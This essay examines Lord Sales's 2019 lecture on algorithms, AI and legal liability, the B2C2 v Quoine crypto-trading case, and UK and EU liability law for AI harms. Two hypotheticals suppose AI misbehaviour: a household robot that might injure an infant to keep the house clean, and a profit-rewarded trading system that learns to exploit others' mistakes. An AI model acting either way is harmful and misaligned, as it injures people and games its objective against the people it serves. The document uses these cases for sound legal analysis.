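# Lord Sales's 2019 lecture on algorithms, artificial intelligence and legal personality

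## The lecture and its question about agency

On 12 November 2019 Lord Sales, then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave a public lecture in London called *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2019). He discussed how the law should deal with computers whose acts no human directly controls. Courts usually look for a person who did something, and then ask what that person meant to do or ought to have foreseen. Lord Sales asked what should happen when a machine stands between the person and the event. He set out several possible answers without choosing among them. Courts could trace the machine's act to the people who programmed it, hold people responsible for the risk they create, or treat the machine itself as a person in law.

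Philip Sales spent much of his career at the bar representing the government, then about ten years as a judge of the High Court and the Court of Appeal. He joined the UK Supreme Court, the country's highest court, in January 2019, according to its official biography of him, *Lord Sales*. He is now the court's Deputy President, its second most senior judge. *Swearing in of Lord Sales as Deputy President and of Lord Doherty*, a notice from the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (a sister court with many of the same judges), set the ceremony for 12 January 2026.

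Lord Sales gave the talk as the Sir Henry Brooke Lecture for BAILII, the British and Irish Legal Information Institute, which publishes judgments online for free. The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer hosted it. Brooke was a judge who chaired BAILII for a decade and helped persuade other judges to number the paragraphs of their judgments so that computers could search them. The lecture does not bind any court, however senior the speaker, because English judges must follow what higher courts have decided in actual cases. Lord Sales took sole responsibility for the views in it and called his thoughts on legal doctrine preliminary.

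Lord Sales published two later versions of the lecture. The first was a revised text in the British journal *Judicial Review* in 2020, according to a note in the second, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (Sales, 2021), which he wrote for Duke University's journal *Judicature*. In the 2021 article, he took account of an appeal in a Singapore case that he had discussed in 2019, and suggested that contract law may have to rest less on consent if trading no longer involves human will.

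### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

Lord Sales describes an algorithm as a set of rules that a computer follows in logical steps. People wrote the rules, so there is still human agency in the background, however complicated the program. One of his examples is a smart contract, an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. If a customer's payment does not register on time, the computer shuts off the service. Many such programs are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, as on a pocket calculator.

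Lord Sales defines artificial intelligence as computer activity that directs and adapts itself in jobs that used to need human judgment on the spot, such as driving a car. Sometimes the system does this through machine learning, improving its responses by learning from large amounts of data with little or no human interference. Artificial intelligence is a problem for lawyers because, as he defines it, the programmers may neither foresee nor control the machine's answers, and the process is so complex that nobody, however well informed, can predict the outcome.

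Sales concedes that no clear line divides algorithms from AI. The *Judicature* version, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), omits this concession and uses a sharper test, taken from a technology website. Under that test, an algorithm follows fixed instructions when triggered, while AI can modify its own algorithms in response to new data. He also softened the point about prediction in that version, writing that people cannot *always* predict the result. This seems safer, because engineers can often predict a good deal about how a system will behave over thousands of journeys even when they cannot predict what it will do at the next junction. However, in *AI and Public Law*, a talk to government lawyers in November 2025, Sales (2025) returned to the 2019 wording almost unchanged.

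Most of the lecture is about algorithms, because Lord Sales thought that this was "really where we are located at the present" and that AI was mostly still to come. Much of it has since arrived. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) roughly estimated that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a human expert around 12 hours. In November 2026 the testing organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities were still rising rapidly. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, however, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

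### Who acted, and with what intention

Lord Sales defines agency as "intelligence-directed activity performed for reasons" and calls it fundamental to legal thought. (Lawyers also use the word for the relation in which one person acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. That is a separate idea and he does not mean it here.)

The law relies on agency even in ordinary cases. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella from a café by mistake has not stolen it, because theft requires dishonesty. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message must pay damages, because a careful driver would have been watching the road. In both cases the court starts with what a person did, then considers that person's state of mind or how a reasonable person would have behaved. Sometimes the court must first decide whose act it was. When a shop assistant sells a kettle, for example,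 the law treats the sale as the shop's. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company.

Now suppose that a driverless car hits the cyclist, an example Lord Sales calls much discussed. The passenger did not steer, and the owner may not have been in the car. The engineers never thought about this junction or this cyclist and, if the car fits Lord Sales's definition of AI, could not have predicted what it would do. All of them can truthfully say they did not hit the cyclist. If no person is legally liable for the injury, there is a liability gap. The writer James Williams, whom Lord Sales quotes, makes a similar point when he says that the fault often lies in how the parts of a complex system interact and not in any one individual's decision.

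Lord Sales is not quite consistent about what has happened in such a case. Early in the lecture he speaks of processes that run without human agency, but near the end he speaks of the agency *of machines* coming between people and events. The first description also fits a landslide, which no one would hold legally responsible. But a machine that acts for reasons would meet his own definition of agency, and asking whether the law should hold it to account would then be much less odd. Lord Sales says only that the machine "seems" to stand in between, and he never settles whether it has reasons. Perhaps he did not need to, since the law already treats companies as persons without a theory of what a company thinks.

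He frames the resulting choice as a series of questions, including whether the law should give machines legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. A company that runs a bakery, for example, can own the ovens, sign the lease and be sued over a bad pie, all separately from the baker. Legal personality is distinct from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose no more than they put in. If the bakery fails with debts of £50,000, a shareholder who invested £1,000 loses only that £1,000. A legislature could grant personality without limited liability, so an objection to one need not apply to the other.

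Lord Sales pairs legal personality with vicarious liability, which is one person's liability for a wrong that another committed, as when a courier firm pays for an injury that its driver carelessly caused. He does not explain the pairing, but the likely reason is that vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer other than the person who pays. The driver is the wrongdoer in the courier example. The van could not be, because it cannot commit a legal wrong, but a machine with legal personality perhaps could, and its owner would then be liable for what it did. Lord Sales devotes about a page and a half out of 25 to legal personality, mostly comparing other writers' positions.

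His alternative still relies on human agency but looks for it elsewhere. His model is tort, the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury. A court would ask who created the risk of the machine doing something of the sort it did, rather than who intended that particular act. A man who lights a bonfire on a windy day may well have to pay for his neighbour's shed if the fire spreads to it, even if he neither meant to burn it down nor knew which way the sparks would fly. Product liability is a related idea, which makes producers and some suppliers liable for harm from a defective product, such as a toaster that catches fire.

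There is also the simpler method of looking at what the programmers had in mind. Lord Sales discusses it later in the lecture because a judge had just used it in the Singapore case *B2C2 v Quoine* to decide whether there had been a mistake when two computer programs traded with each other. He thought this method might one day seem "completely unreal", as programs grow more sophisticated and independent. Reports of the evening made him sound surer than he was. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI* (2019), judges would soon be unable to identify the humans behind the programs, but the sentence in the lecture uses the word "may" twice.

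### Ignorance, secrecy and rigid code

Lord Sales sees three problems underneath all of this, and they would trouble a court whichever answer the law adopted.

Lord Sales says that lawyers, himself included, do not understand code, and that society in general does not either. People who do not know how easily programs go wrong tend to forget that people write code and can correct it. In a later talk, which Hilborne (2026) reported in *Sales* for the website Legal Futures, he warned that if AI takes over the research and drafting from which junior lawyers learn, the profession may stop producing people who can check the AI's work. He suggested that some lawyers may have to train without AI.

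Companies also keep their code secret for commercial reasons, so even an expert may be unable to work out what a program did, and a person harmed by it will struggle to prove that anybody was at fault. Governments make this worse when they hand the design of public services to technology companies. The main remedy Lord Sales proposed in 2019 for both ignorance and secrecy was an expert commission with access to confidential code.

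Access may not be enough, though. In 2025 Sales distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, most people's inability to read code, and complexity that would make the system hard for any human to understand. His 2019 list of problems includes the first two but not the third, which is probably the most serious for AI, although his definition of AI more or less implies it. A court can order a company to hand over its code and can hear from an expert who has read it, but neither step helps much if the expert cannot follow how the system reached its answer.

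The remaining problem is rigidity. Lord Sales says that law, like code, is "a sort of algorithmic discipline", in which legal result Z follows if facts A, B and C are present. But people apply the law and can adjust it a little as they do, which is how much of the law has changed over time. He borrows a comparison from Richard Susskind, who writes on technology and the legal profession. Someone playing the card game Patience with real cards can break a rule or try out a new one, but the computer version makes moves outside the rules impossible.

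Lord Sales connects this with a difficulty that Aristotle described. Whoever makes a rule cannot foresee every case it will apply to, so the rule will sometimes defeat its own purpose. Aristotle's answer was *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity, which lets the person applying the rule adapt it to the case. Suppose that a claimant misses the deadline for a welfare payment because she is in hospital. An official with discretion can accept the late form, but a program with a cut-off date will reject it unless the programmers included an exception for people in hospital. Lord Sales fears that code will in this way fix existing power relations and the coders' unspoken biases in place, until they look natural and people stop questioning them.

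Lord Sales's complaint about rigidity applies to algorithms. His worry about AI is nearly the opposite, that nobody can tell in advance what it will do. He even thought AI might one day relieve the rigidity, because he saw spotting a hard case as ultimately a matter of recognising patterns. A future system might refer such cases to a human judge, or decide them as well as a judge would, but he said "we are not there yet".

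Lord Sales thought the main response would have to come from legislation, and from cooperation between countries because digital services cross borders so easily. The common law, which judges build up case by case, has managed large changes before. In a 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, for example, judges made manufacturers liable to consumers for carelessness. But the common law moves slowly and has a limited capacity to change, and Lord Sales thought the technology was too fast and too technical for it. He thought it might help "in the margins".

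Sales later gave the courts a somewhat larger role. Speaking in 2025 about decisions that public bodies make by computer, he still thought Parliament was best placed to give guidance. But he pointed out that parliamentary time is limited, and that until Parliament acts, judges will have to work from established principles, case by case.

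## Tracing a program's acts to its programmer

Lord Sales illustrated this method with a Singapore case that arose from cryptocurrency trades nobody noticed until the next day. Simon Thorley gave the trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), in the Singapore International Commercial Court eight months before the lecture. The Singapore Court of Appeal gave its judgment, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), three months after the lecture.

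### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran an online exchange where people swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also by far the exchange's biggest market maker, constantly placing buy and sell orders so that other users had someone to trade with. One of its programs set these orders using prices fetched from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which could no longer fetch prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was off. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

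B2C2, an English company, was another market maker on the exchange. Its director Maxime Boonen had written nearly all of its trading software, which calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders, the software could not have calculated a price and would have stopped working, so Boonen added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, at which it would offer to sell. He had started with a much higher price, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

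On 19 April the shortage of orders affected two of Quoine's customers, a firm called Pulsar and Mr Tomita, who had borrowed ether from it. Quoine's system calculated from the few remaining orders that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoin in 13 trades (the trial judge counted seven). At the market rate it would have received about 12.4 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system did not check this and sold about 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

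Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because, under Quoine's terms, a completed order was "irreversible". Quoine's main defence was that a mistake had made the trades invalid.

### Whose knowledge counts

People who make a bad bargain by mistake are usually bound by it, because courts judge a contract by what the parties appeared to agree. Unilateral mistake is an exception that applies when one party is mistaken and the other knows it. If a shop accidentally lists a £1,500 laptop at £15 and a customer who has noticed the error orders a hundred, the shop need not deliver them.

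The mistake generally has to be about a term of the deal, such as the price, not just the background. In an 1871 English case, a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats, thinking they were old, and the farmer delivered new ones. The judges said this mistake would not release the buyer even if the farmer knew of it. The farmer would also have to know that the buyer thought the farmer was *promising* old oats.

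Singapore has two versions of the rule. At common law, the contract is void from the start, but only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. In equity, here meaning the body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law, a court can set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

Both versions require somebody who knew or should have known, but nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when the programs made them. Quoine suggested asking what the traders would have known if they had met face to face on 19 April. Thorley called this "wholly artificial", because everyone had chosen to trade by computer.

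Thorley began with the example of a kitchen blender, in passages that the Singapore Court of Appeal later quoted. To find out what a blender was meant to do, a court would ask the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. But whoever switches on a trading program may have no idea why it offers a particular price, so Thorley looked to the person who wrote it and what he knew at the time. That programmer, Boonen, had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a sale at 10 bitcoin was unlikely, but he did not believe that only a mistaken trader would agree to one. Thorley found his programming opportunistic but not sinister, and Quoine's defence failed. Thorley limited this approach to deterministic programs, and expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

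Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with him on this point, in a judgment by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon. They reasoned that a driver who puts money into a car park's ticket machine makes a contract with the owner, even if the owner is asleep at the time. Similarly, B2C2 had accepted in advance whatever its program agreed to within its settings. A deterministic program can only do what its programmer laid down, so the judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

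The majority also considered a longer period than Thorley, who had looked at the time of programming. They looked at everything up to the contract, because someone might write a program innocently, learn later that it was about to profit from another person's error, and leave it running. Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had complained that Thorley's approach expected programmers to foresee mistakes as if they were Nostradamus. The judges replied that a programmer need only have had the *kind* of mistake in mind.

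However, the longer period gives traders some reason not to monitor their programs. A trader who deliberately ignores the obvious is treated as knowing it, but one who has simply gone home for the day is not. According to Boonen's evidence in the Singapore International Commercial Court, B2C2's staff monitored trades only from 8 am to 6 pm, and these trades took place late in the evening. If he had stayed up, realised that a fault was emptying the exchange and left his program on, B2C2 might have lost the case.

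The majority also rejected the defence because both programs had worked exactly as people had designed them to, so there was no mistake about the price or any other term. The customers' mistake was to assume that Quoine's exchange would keep working. Without a mistake about a term, the common law version of the defence failed, so the judges did not strictly need to ask what the programmer knew for that version. They left open whether equity also requires a mistake about a term, so their findings about Boonen mattered more to the equitable version.

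### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court, dissented in the Singapore Court of Appeal and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that nobody had been mistaken about a term and relied only on equity. He objected that the majority's test leaves out the circumstances of the actual deal, which are normally central. When a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market can see the mistake. Boonen had no such circumstances to consider because he wrote his code many months before the trades. Under the majority's test, Quoine would have had to prove either that Boonen had foreseen this particular breakdown, which was impossible, or that he thought a sale at 10 bitcoin could only ever result from a mistake.

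Mance would instead ask what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what had actually happened. If the trader would have seen at once that a fundamental error had occurred, a court could set the trade aside. Mance thought B2C2's own reaction made the answer clear. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". His company was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could tell that no extraordinary event had moved the market. The majority thought the email showed Boonen's view after the trades, which was too late to count, and that his surprise suggested he had never planned to exploit an error.

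B2C2 had not tricked anyone into trading, but Mance thought it unconscionable to keep a benefit that one immediately recognises as the result of an error. He compared the case to one he had decided in England, in which a man bought a car, received a valuable number plate with it by mistake, and refused to give the plate back. Mance had held that the man was unjustly enriched.

Mance accepted that Quoine had been careless, but did not think this justified a loss of perhaps millions of dollars. A mouse could have caused the same result by eating through a cable. Equity could also protect innocent third parties, by refusing to undo a trade if someone else had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think people who trade by computer accept the risk of every malfunction.

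The majority's best reply is that these traders had chosen a system in which nobody checked the price before a trade was completed. They could have bargained for a right to check it, but had not. Certainty matters to traders, who may act on a completed trade within minutes. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. A price 250 times too high is an easy case, but it would be harder to judge one that was three times too high during a market panic.

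But Mance's test also depends on whether anything except an error could explain the price, and in a panic something usually could. His result seems fairer on these facts, and his test would still work for a program whose programmer had no idea what it would offer. It may be harder to use in England because, as the majority noted, English case law seems on balance not to let courts undo a contract in equity for unilateral mistake.

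### Less weight on consent

In the *Judicature* version, Sales repeated his prediction about looking back to the programmers' minds, changing "completely unreal" to "completely illogical", and suggested what might replace this method. If trading no longer involves human will, he wrote, the law may have to give up "the fetishization of consent" as the basic justification for contracts. Courts might give more weight to whether someone had received a benefit or relied on the deal. They might also ask whether the exchange was fair, an older idea that judges marginalized in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as they came to focus on freedom of contract. Consent would still play a significant role, but he thought it "open to question" whether the B2C2 contract would survive under standards of fair exchange.

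Sales cites Mance's dissent in a footnote, but the two judges' positions differ. Mance asks whether the price of 10 bitcoin for one ether was obviously an error, not whether it was fair. If a desperate buyer had known the market rate and paid 10 bitcoin anyway because he needed ether within the minute, nobody would have made a mistake. Mance would presumably enforce that trade, while a court looking for a fair exchange might not.

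Sales's suggestion is therefore the more radical of the two, because it would change what makes a contract binding. He does not say how far a price could differ from the market price before a court intervened, which would matter to traders, many of whom make their living by finding prices they think are wrong. Reliance would not have helped B2C2 much either. B2C2 got its ether back when Quoine reversed the trades, and its only obvious act in reliance on them was to resell some of the bitcoin.

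### When nobody chose the price

Boonen typed in the fallback price of 10 bitcoin himself. A firm might instead train a trading system on years of market data, reward it for making profits, and never write in a fallback price. Suppose the orders on an exchange run out and the system offers ether at 10 bitcoin, because high offers in empty markets have made profits before. Its engineers never imagined this offer, so they did not know that only a mistaken trader would accept it. On a strict reading of the majority's test, the firm keeps the money, and a firm is safer the less its engineers understand their system. Low and Mik had warned that automated traders might escape the rule on unilateral mistake entirely, and the majority's answer to them works much better when a programmer picked the price.

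A court could try to keep the test by asking a broader question. The majority already accepted that it is enough for the programmer to know about a kind of mistake and that, in equity, it can be enough that the programmer ought to have known. Engineers who reward a system for profit probably ought to know that it may learn to profit from other people's errors, especially if it did so in testing. But a court that reasons this way is asking whether the engineers designed and ran the system responsibly, rather than looking for the thought behind a particular offer.

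Identifying the programmer may also be hard. Boonen had written nearly all of B2C2's code and was a director of the company, so it was easy to treat his knowledge as the company's. If a firm rents its model from a large developer, the engineers who trained the model may never have heard of the firm or the exchange.

Some lawyers think these difficulties are exaggerated. Jerrold Soh argues in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* (2023) that the law mostly needs a better description of AI, not new rules. He borrows the term "dispositionism" from psychology, where it means explaining people's behaviour by their character while neglecting their circumstances. For example, people who say a car "drove itself" into a pedestrian have already partly assumed that its makers are not to blame.

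Soh points out that a trained model is still a formula. In one of his examples, a program predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. A programmer might decide that each past violent offence adds 3 points to the score, or a learning algorithm might calculate from data that it should add 1.5. Either way, the finished formula gives the same output for the same input until someone retrains it. Soh accepts that large models can be extremely hard to understand, but he says the legal system is too, and nobody concludes from this that it acts autonomously.

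Soh also uses cases about defamatory search results to show how much a ruling can depend on the way a judge describes the program. One English judge stressed that web-crawling "robots" had done all the work, and held that the search company had not published the words. An Australian judge held that Google intended to publish whatever its systems produced, because it had designed them for that purpose. As Soh acknowledges, the facts also differed, because Google had notice of the material in the Australian litigation. Australia's highest court sided with Google in a later case. Soh proposes that courts establish how a system works and then identify everyone who shaped its behaviour. Because a contract is harder to divide among several people than damages are, he suggests attributing it to whoever contributed most.

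Soh's confidence in existing law has official support, at least for simpler programs. In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that existing law could accommodate smart legal contracts without new legislation. The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal thought the same about algorithmic trading, though they did not rule out legislation later.

Soh is right that a trained model can be deterministic. Yet its responses come from training that no programmer spelled out, which exposes a weakness in the Singapore majority's assumption that a deterministic program cannot develop its own responses to new conditions. Determinism alone therefore cannot explain why Boonen's state of mind mattered, which was because he had chosen the price. Soh can find people to hold responsible for a learning system, but unilateral mistake also requires somebody who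 knew or should have known about the error, and there may be no such person if nobody chose the price.

Soh's suggestion about contracts is less convincing. If the developer of a rented model contributed most to an offer, it would become a party to the trade, even though the trading firm had opened the account and would keep the profit. Parts of the article are also out of date. Soh finished it in 2022 and illustrated the limits of AI with a chatbot that could only answer text with text. AI agents now log in to websites and act there on people's behalf.

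Courts seem to find it easier to decide who is responsible for such a system than to decide what anybody knew. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. It held the airline liable for a careless misstatement because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal did not need to examine the programmers' state of mind, since the question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate.

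PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that an American appeal court has since ruled that a person who directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected website is responsible for the access. By the same logic, a trading firm could hardly deny that its system's offers were its own. But if the other side had made a mistake, a court would still have to decide whose knowledge of the mistake counted.

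## Responsibility for designing and running a system

A person injured by a machine does not usually have to prove what anybody knew. It may be enough that somebody created a danger and is answerable for it. This idea underlies the alternative to legal personality that Sales described in one sentence as "risk creation, on a tort model".

Lord Sales did not explain what he meant by a tort model, and tort law has at least two. In negligence, people who create a risk pay only if they were careless. Under strict liability they pay even if they took every care, as the maker of a defective toaster generally does. "Risk creation" sounds more like strict liability. But elsewhere in the lecture he called for legal obligations on those who design and operate these systems to have regard to the people affected and protect their interests, which could fit either model. The difference matters most when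 a system causes serious harm even though the company responsible for it was careful.

### A careful manufacturer and an injured child

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform, gives an example of this. A company sells a robot that cleans and does small repairs around the house without supervision. The designers built it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, followed every applicable standard, and tested it an enormous number of times without an injury. One of the robots then injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. It may have misclassified the child as rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

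To win a negligence claim, the child would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. The Law Commission thinks foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it seems, even though no robot had ever hurt anyone in testing. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the company need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Anyone who sends a machine around a home where a baby lives can foresee that it might somehow hurt the baby.

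This reasoning could go too far. If everybody knows that AI systems do unexpected things, arguably all of those things are foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement no longer protects anyone. The Law Commission mentions this problem but does not try to solve it.

The child could still lose, because a company that took all reasonable precautions was not careless. Nobody would then be liable in negligence, even though the harm was foreseeable.

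The child must also prove causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for the company's carelessness. This is hard when nobody can explain what the robot did. If the company had skipped tests with crawling infants, the child's lawyers would need to show that those tests would probably have revealed the fault, and the company could reply that the robot might well have passed them. The lawyers would also need expensive experts, and commercial secrecy could again obstruct them.

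When more companies are involved, it can be unclear which of them owed the duty. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a healthcare provider uses an AI system to help diagnose patients. The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have used the system as intended. The firm that prepared the training data may have had a large influence on a wrong diagnosis, but it will never meet a patient, and it is uncertain whether it owes the patient a duty of care.

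The Law Commission would ask whether a particular liability gap is unsatisfactory, given the reasons for having liability. It does not assume that the law should fill every gap. People already suffer injuries for which nobody has to pay, for example when a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian.

That caution is sensible, but the robot seems a poor case for leaving the loss with the family. The company chose to put robots in people's homes and made money from them. It can also insure against rare accidents and add the cost of insurance to the robots' price, which a family cannot easily do. As the Law Commission notes, European countries adopted strict product liability from the 1980s partly to place responsibility on the businesses best able to reduce harm and insure against it.

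Product liability would probably help this family. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to physical goods such as a robot, and the child would not have to prove carelessness. The family would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury. The Law Commission uses the example only to explore negligence, so the gap in liability is narrower than it first appears. But the Act gives producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed them to discover the defect. The company would surely rely on this defence if nobody could find the fault even after the accident.

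### Harm from software alone

Suppose the company sells an app that tells parents how much medicine to give a child, and the app recommends a dangerous dose. The Law Commission doubts that the 1987 Act covers software. If the Act does not, the family would probably have to prove negligence, with the difficulties described above. In 2025 the Law Commission had a pending project on product liability, part of which will consider AI, but the 1987 Act remains the main statute.

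The EU has settled this point by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. A company can be liable for faults that appear after the sale if it still controls the software, for instance through updates. These rules, which do not apply in Great Britain, would help the family with the app, and perhaps the family with the robot even more.

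The UK has relied on guidance instead. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a government-supported group that explains how English law applies to new technology. On 7 July 2026, it published a legal statement on liability for AI harms, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with these harms without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but courts may well find it persuasive.

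Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce also concluded that developers of general-purpose AI models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain. Professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. The limit on developers' liability will protect them less than it seems to if courts accept that almost any injury from an unpredictable system is foreseeable in general terms.

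The Taskforce's conclusion could also hold even if many injuries went uncompensated. A judge could decide the robot case under the existing law of negligence by finding that the company had been careful, and the claim would then fail. Whether that result is acceptable is a separate question, probably one for Parliament.

### Driverless cars

Parliament had already legislated for one such machine, the driverless car, though Lord Sales did not mention this. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for the resulting injuries. The cyclist from the earlier example would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless.

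The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurance company is much better placed than an injured cyclist to hire experts and argue about software. The insurer can pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame. It can also exclude or limit its liability for the owner's injuries if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update he knew was critical to safety.

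These provisions have been in force since April 2021, but they depend on an official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, which was still empty in mid-2025.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a fuller system, under which the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves. Each vehicle will need an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, to take responsibility for how it drives. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. Someone sitting in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but will keep other duties, such as making sure it is insured. The government will be able to fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company will commit a crime if it withholds important safety information.

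Most of this is not yet operating. In June 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services from spring 2026.

The two Acts deal with Lord Sales's example without making the car a legal person, which could own property and be sued. Some writers would combine compulsory insurance with legal personality, but here the insurance works without it. The same approach would be harder to apply to household robots or medical apps, because their owners do not already have to buy insurance as motorists do.

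### An algorithm commission

Lord Sales did not think that rights to sue would be enough, because people often lack the knowledge or power to use them. He proposed that an expert commission examine important systems before they could do harm. Coding technicians would staff the commission, with help from lawyers and ethicists. It could see commercially sensitive code on the strict condition that it kept the code confidential.

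A government department would assess the impact of a new program before introducing it, much as it now assesses effects on the environment and equality. But the department may not understand the program, especially if a contractor designed it, and members of Parliament are unlikely to understand it any better. The algorithm commission would provide the missing expertise. It would also invite comments from interested groups and publish as much of its findings as it could. Lord Sales compared this with the work of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks draft laws and reports any problems.

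Lord Sales thought private companies would be harder to supervise. Their programs come from all over the world, so the algorithm commission would need some way to find the important ones, and might have to concentrate on testing them after release. Government programs would also need a second review after a period of use, because some effects appear only then. He warned that this "will not be cheap", but thought the cost proportionate to the risks.

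The algorithm commission would also help the courts. Someone who challenges a government program may need to see its code. Each side may then call experts and cross-examine the other's, which is slow and expensive. Lord Sales suggested that a court could instead send the code to the commission or an independent expert for a neutral report. The commission could also ask a court for guidance on a human rights question.

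Lord Sales considered several roles for the commission. It could simply inform the government, Parliament, the courts and the public. It could be a regulator like those for water or electricity, making sure that essential services were available to everyone and met proper standards. "More ambitiously", it could be "a sort of constitutional court" that held code to basic principles, including human rights. Legal Futures ran the headline *Supreme Court judge calls for independent algorithm regulator*, although he had said only that "one could conceive of" the commission as a regulator.

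The roles could conflict. If the algorithm commission approved a program for detecting benefit fraud, and a claimant later argued in court that the program was discriminatory, the commission would hardly be a neutral expert. Lord Sales's alternative, an independently appointed expert, would be better in such a case.

A review could also affect claims for compensation. If the algorithm commission had warned the robot's manufacturer about crawling infants, the company would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. But a favourable report would help the company show that it had been careful, which might weaken the family's negligence claim.

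Lord Sales himself raised the objection that the algorithm commission would be "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite". He replied that this is to some degree unavoidable, because the purpose is to have experts do for society what society cannot do for itself. He would reduce the danger by making the commission's procedures and reports as open as possible. This only partly answers the objection, because companies would let the commission see their code on the promise that it would not publish it. Outsiders therefore could not fully check the commission's work, though they could compare its reports with what the programs later did.

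Neither the algorithm commission nor the courts could look at every decision that a program makes. Lord Sales suggested that people who think a government program has treated them wrongly might ask for a more detailed assessment, a sort of "advanced search option" with a longer form that takes more account of their circumstances. He also suggested that where many people have the same complaint, courts and litigants could bring the cases together or use a few as test cases.

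### What happened after the lecture

In a footnote, Lord Sales cited a newspaper report of a legal challenge to the Home Office's visa "streaming tool", which sorted applications by risk. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants brought the challenge, arguing that the tool was discriminatory and irrational. Foxglove, a campaign group that worked on the challenge, says in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* that the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, whose applicants automatically received a red rating and were likely to be refused. It also says that past refusals fed back into the system and made later refusals more likely.

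The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020, before a court had heard the case, so there was no judgment for later courts to follow. It also promised to assess the effects of any replacement on equality and data protection and to disclose the results, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The promised assessment was much like the advance review that Lord Sales wanted, but it came from a lawsuit and applied to one system. The main difficulty was finding out that the list of nationalities existed, since it did not take a computer scientist to explain it.

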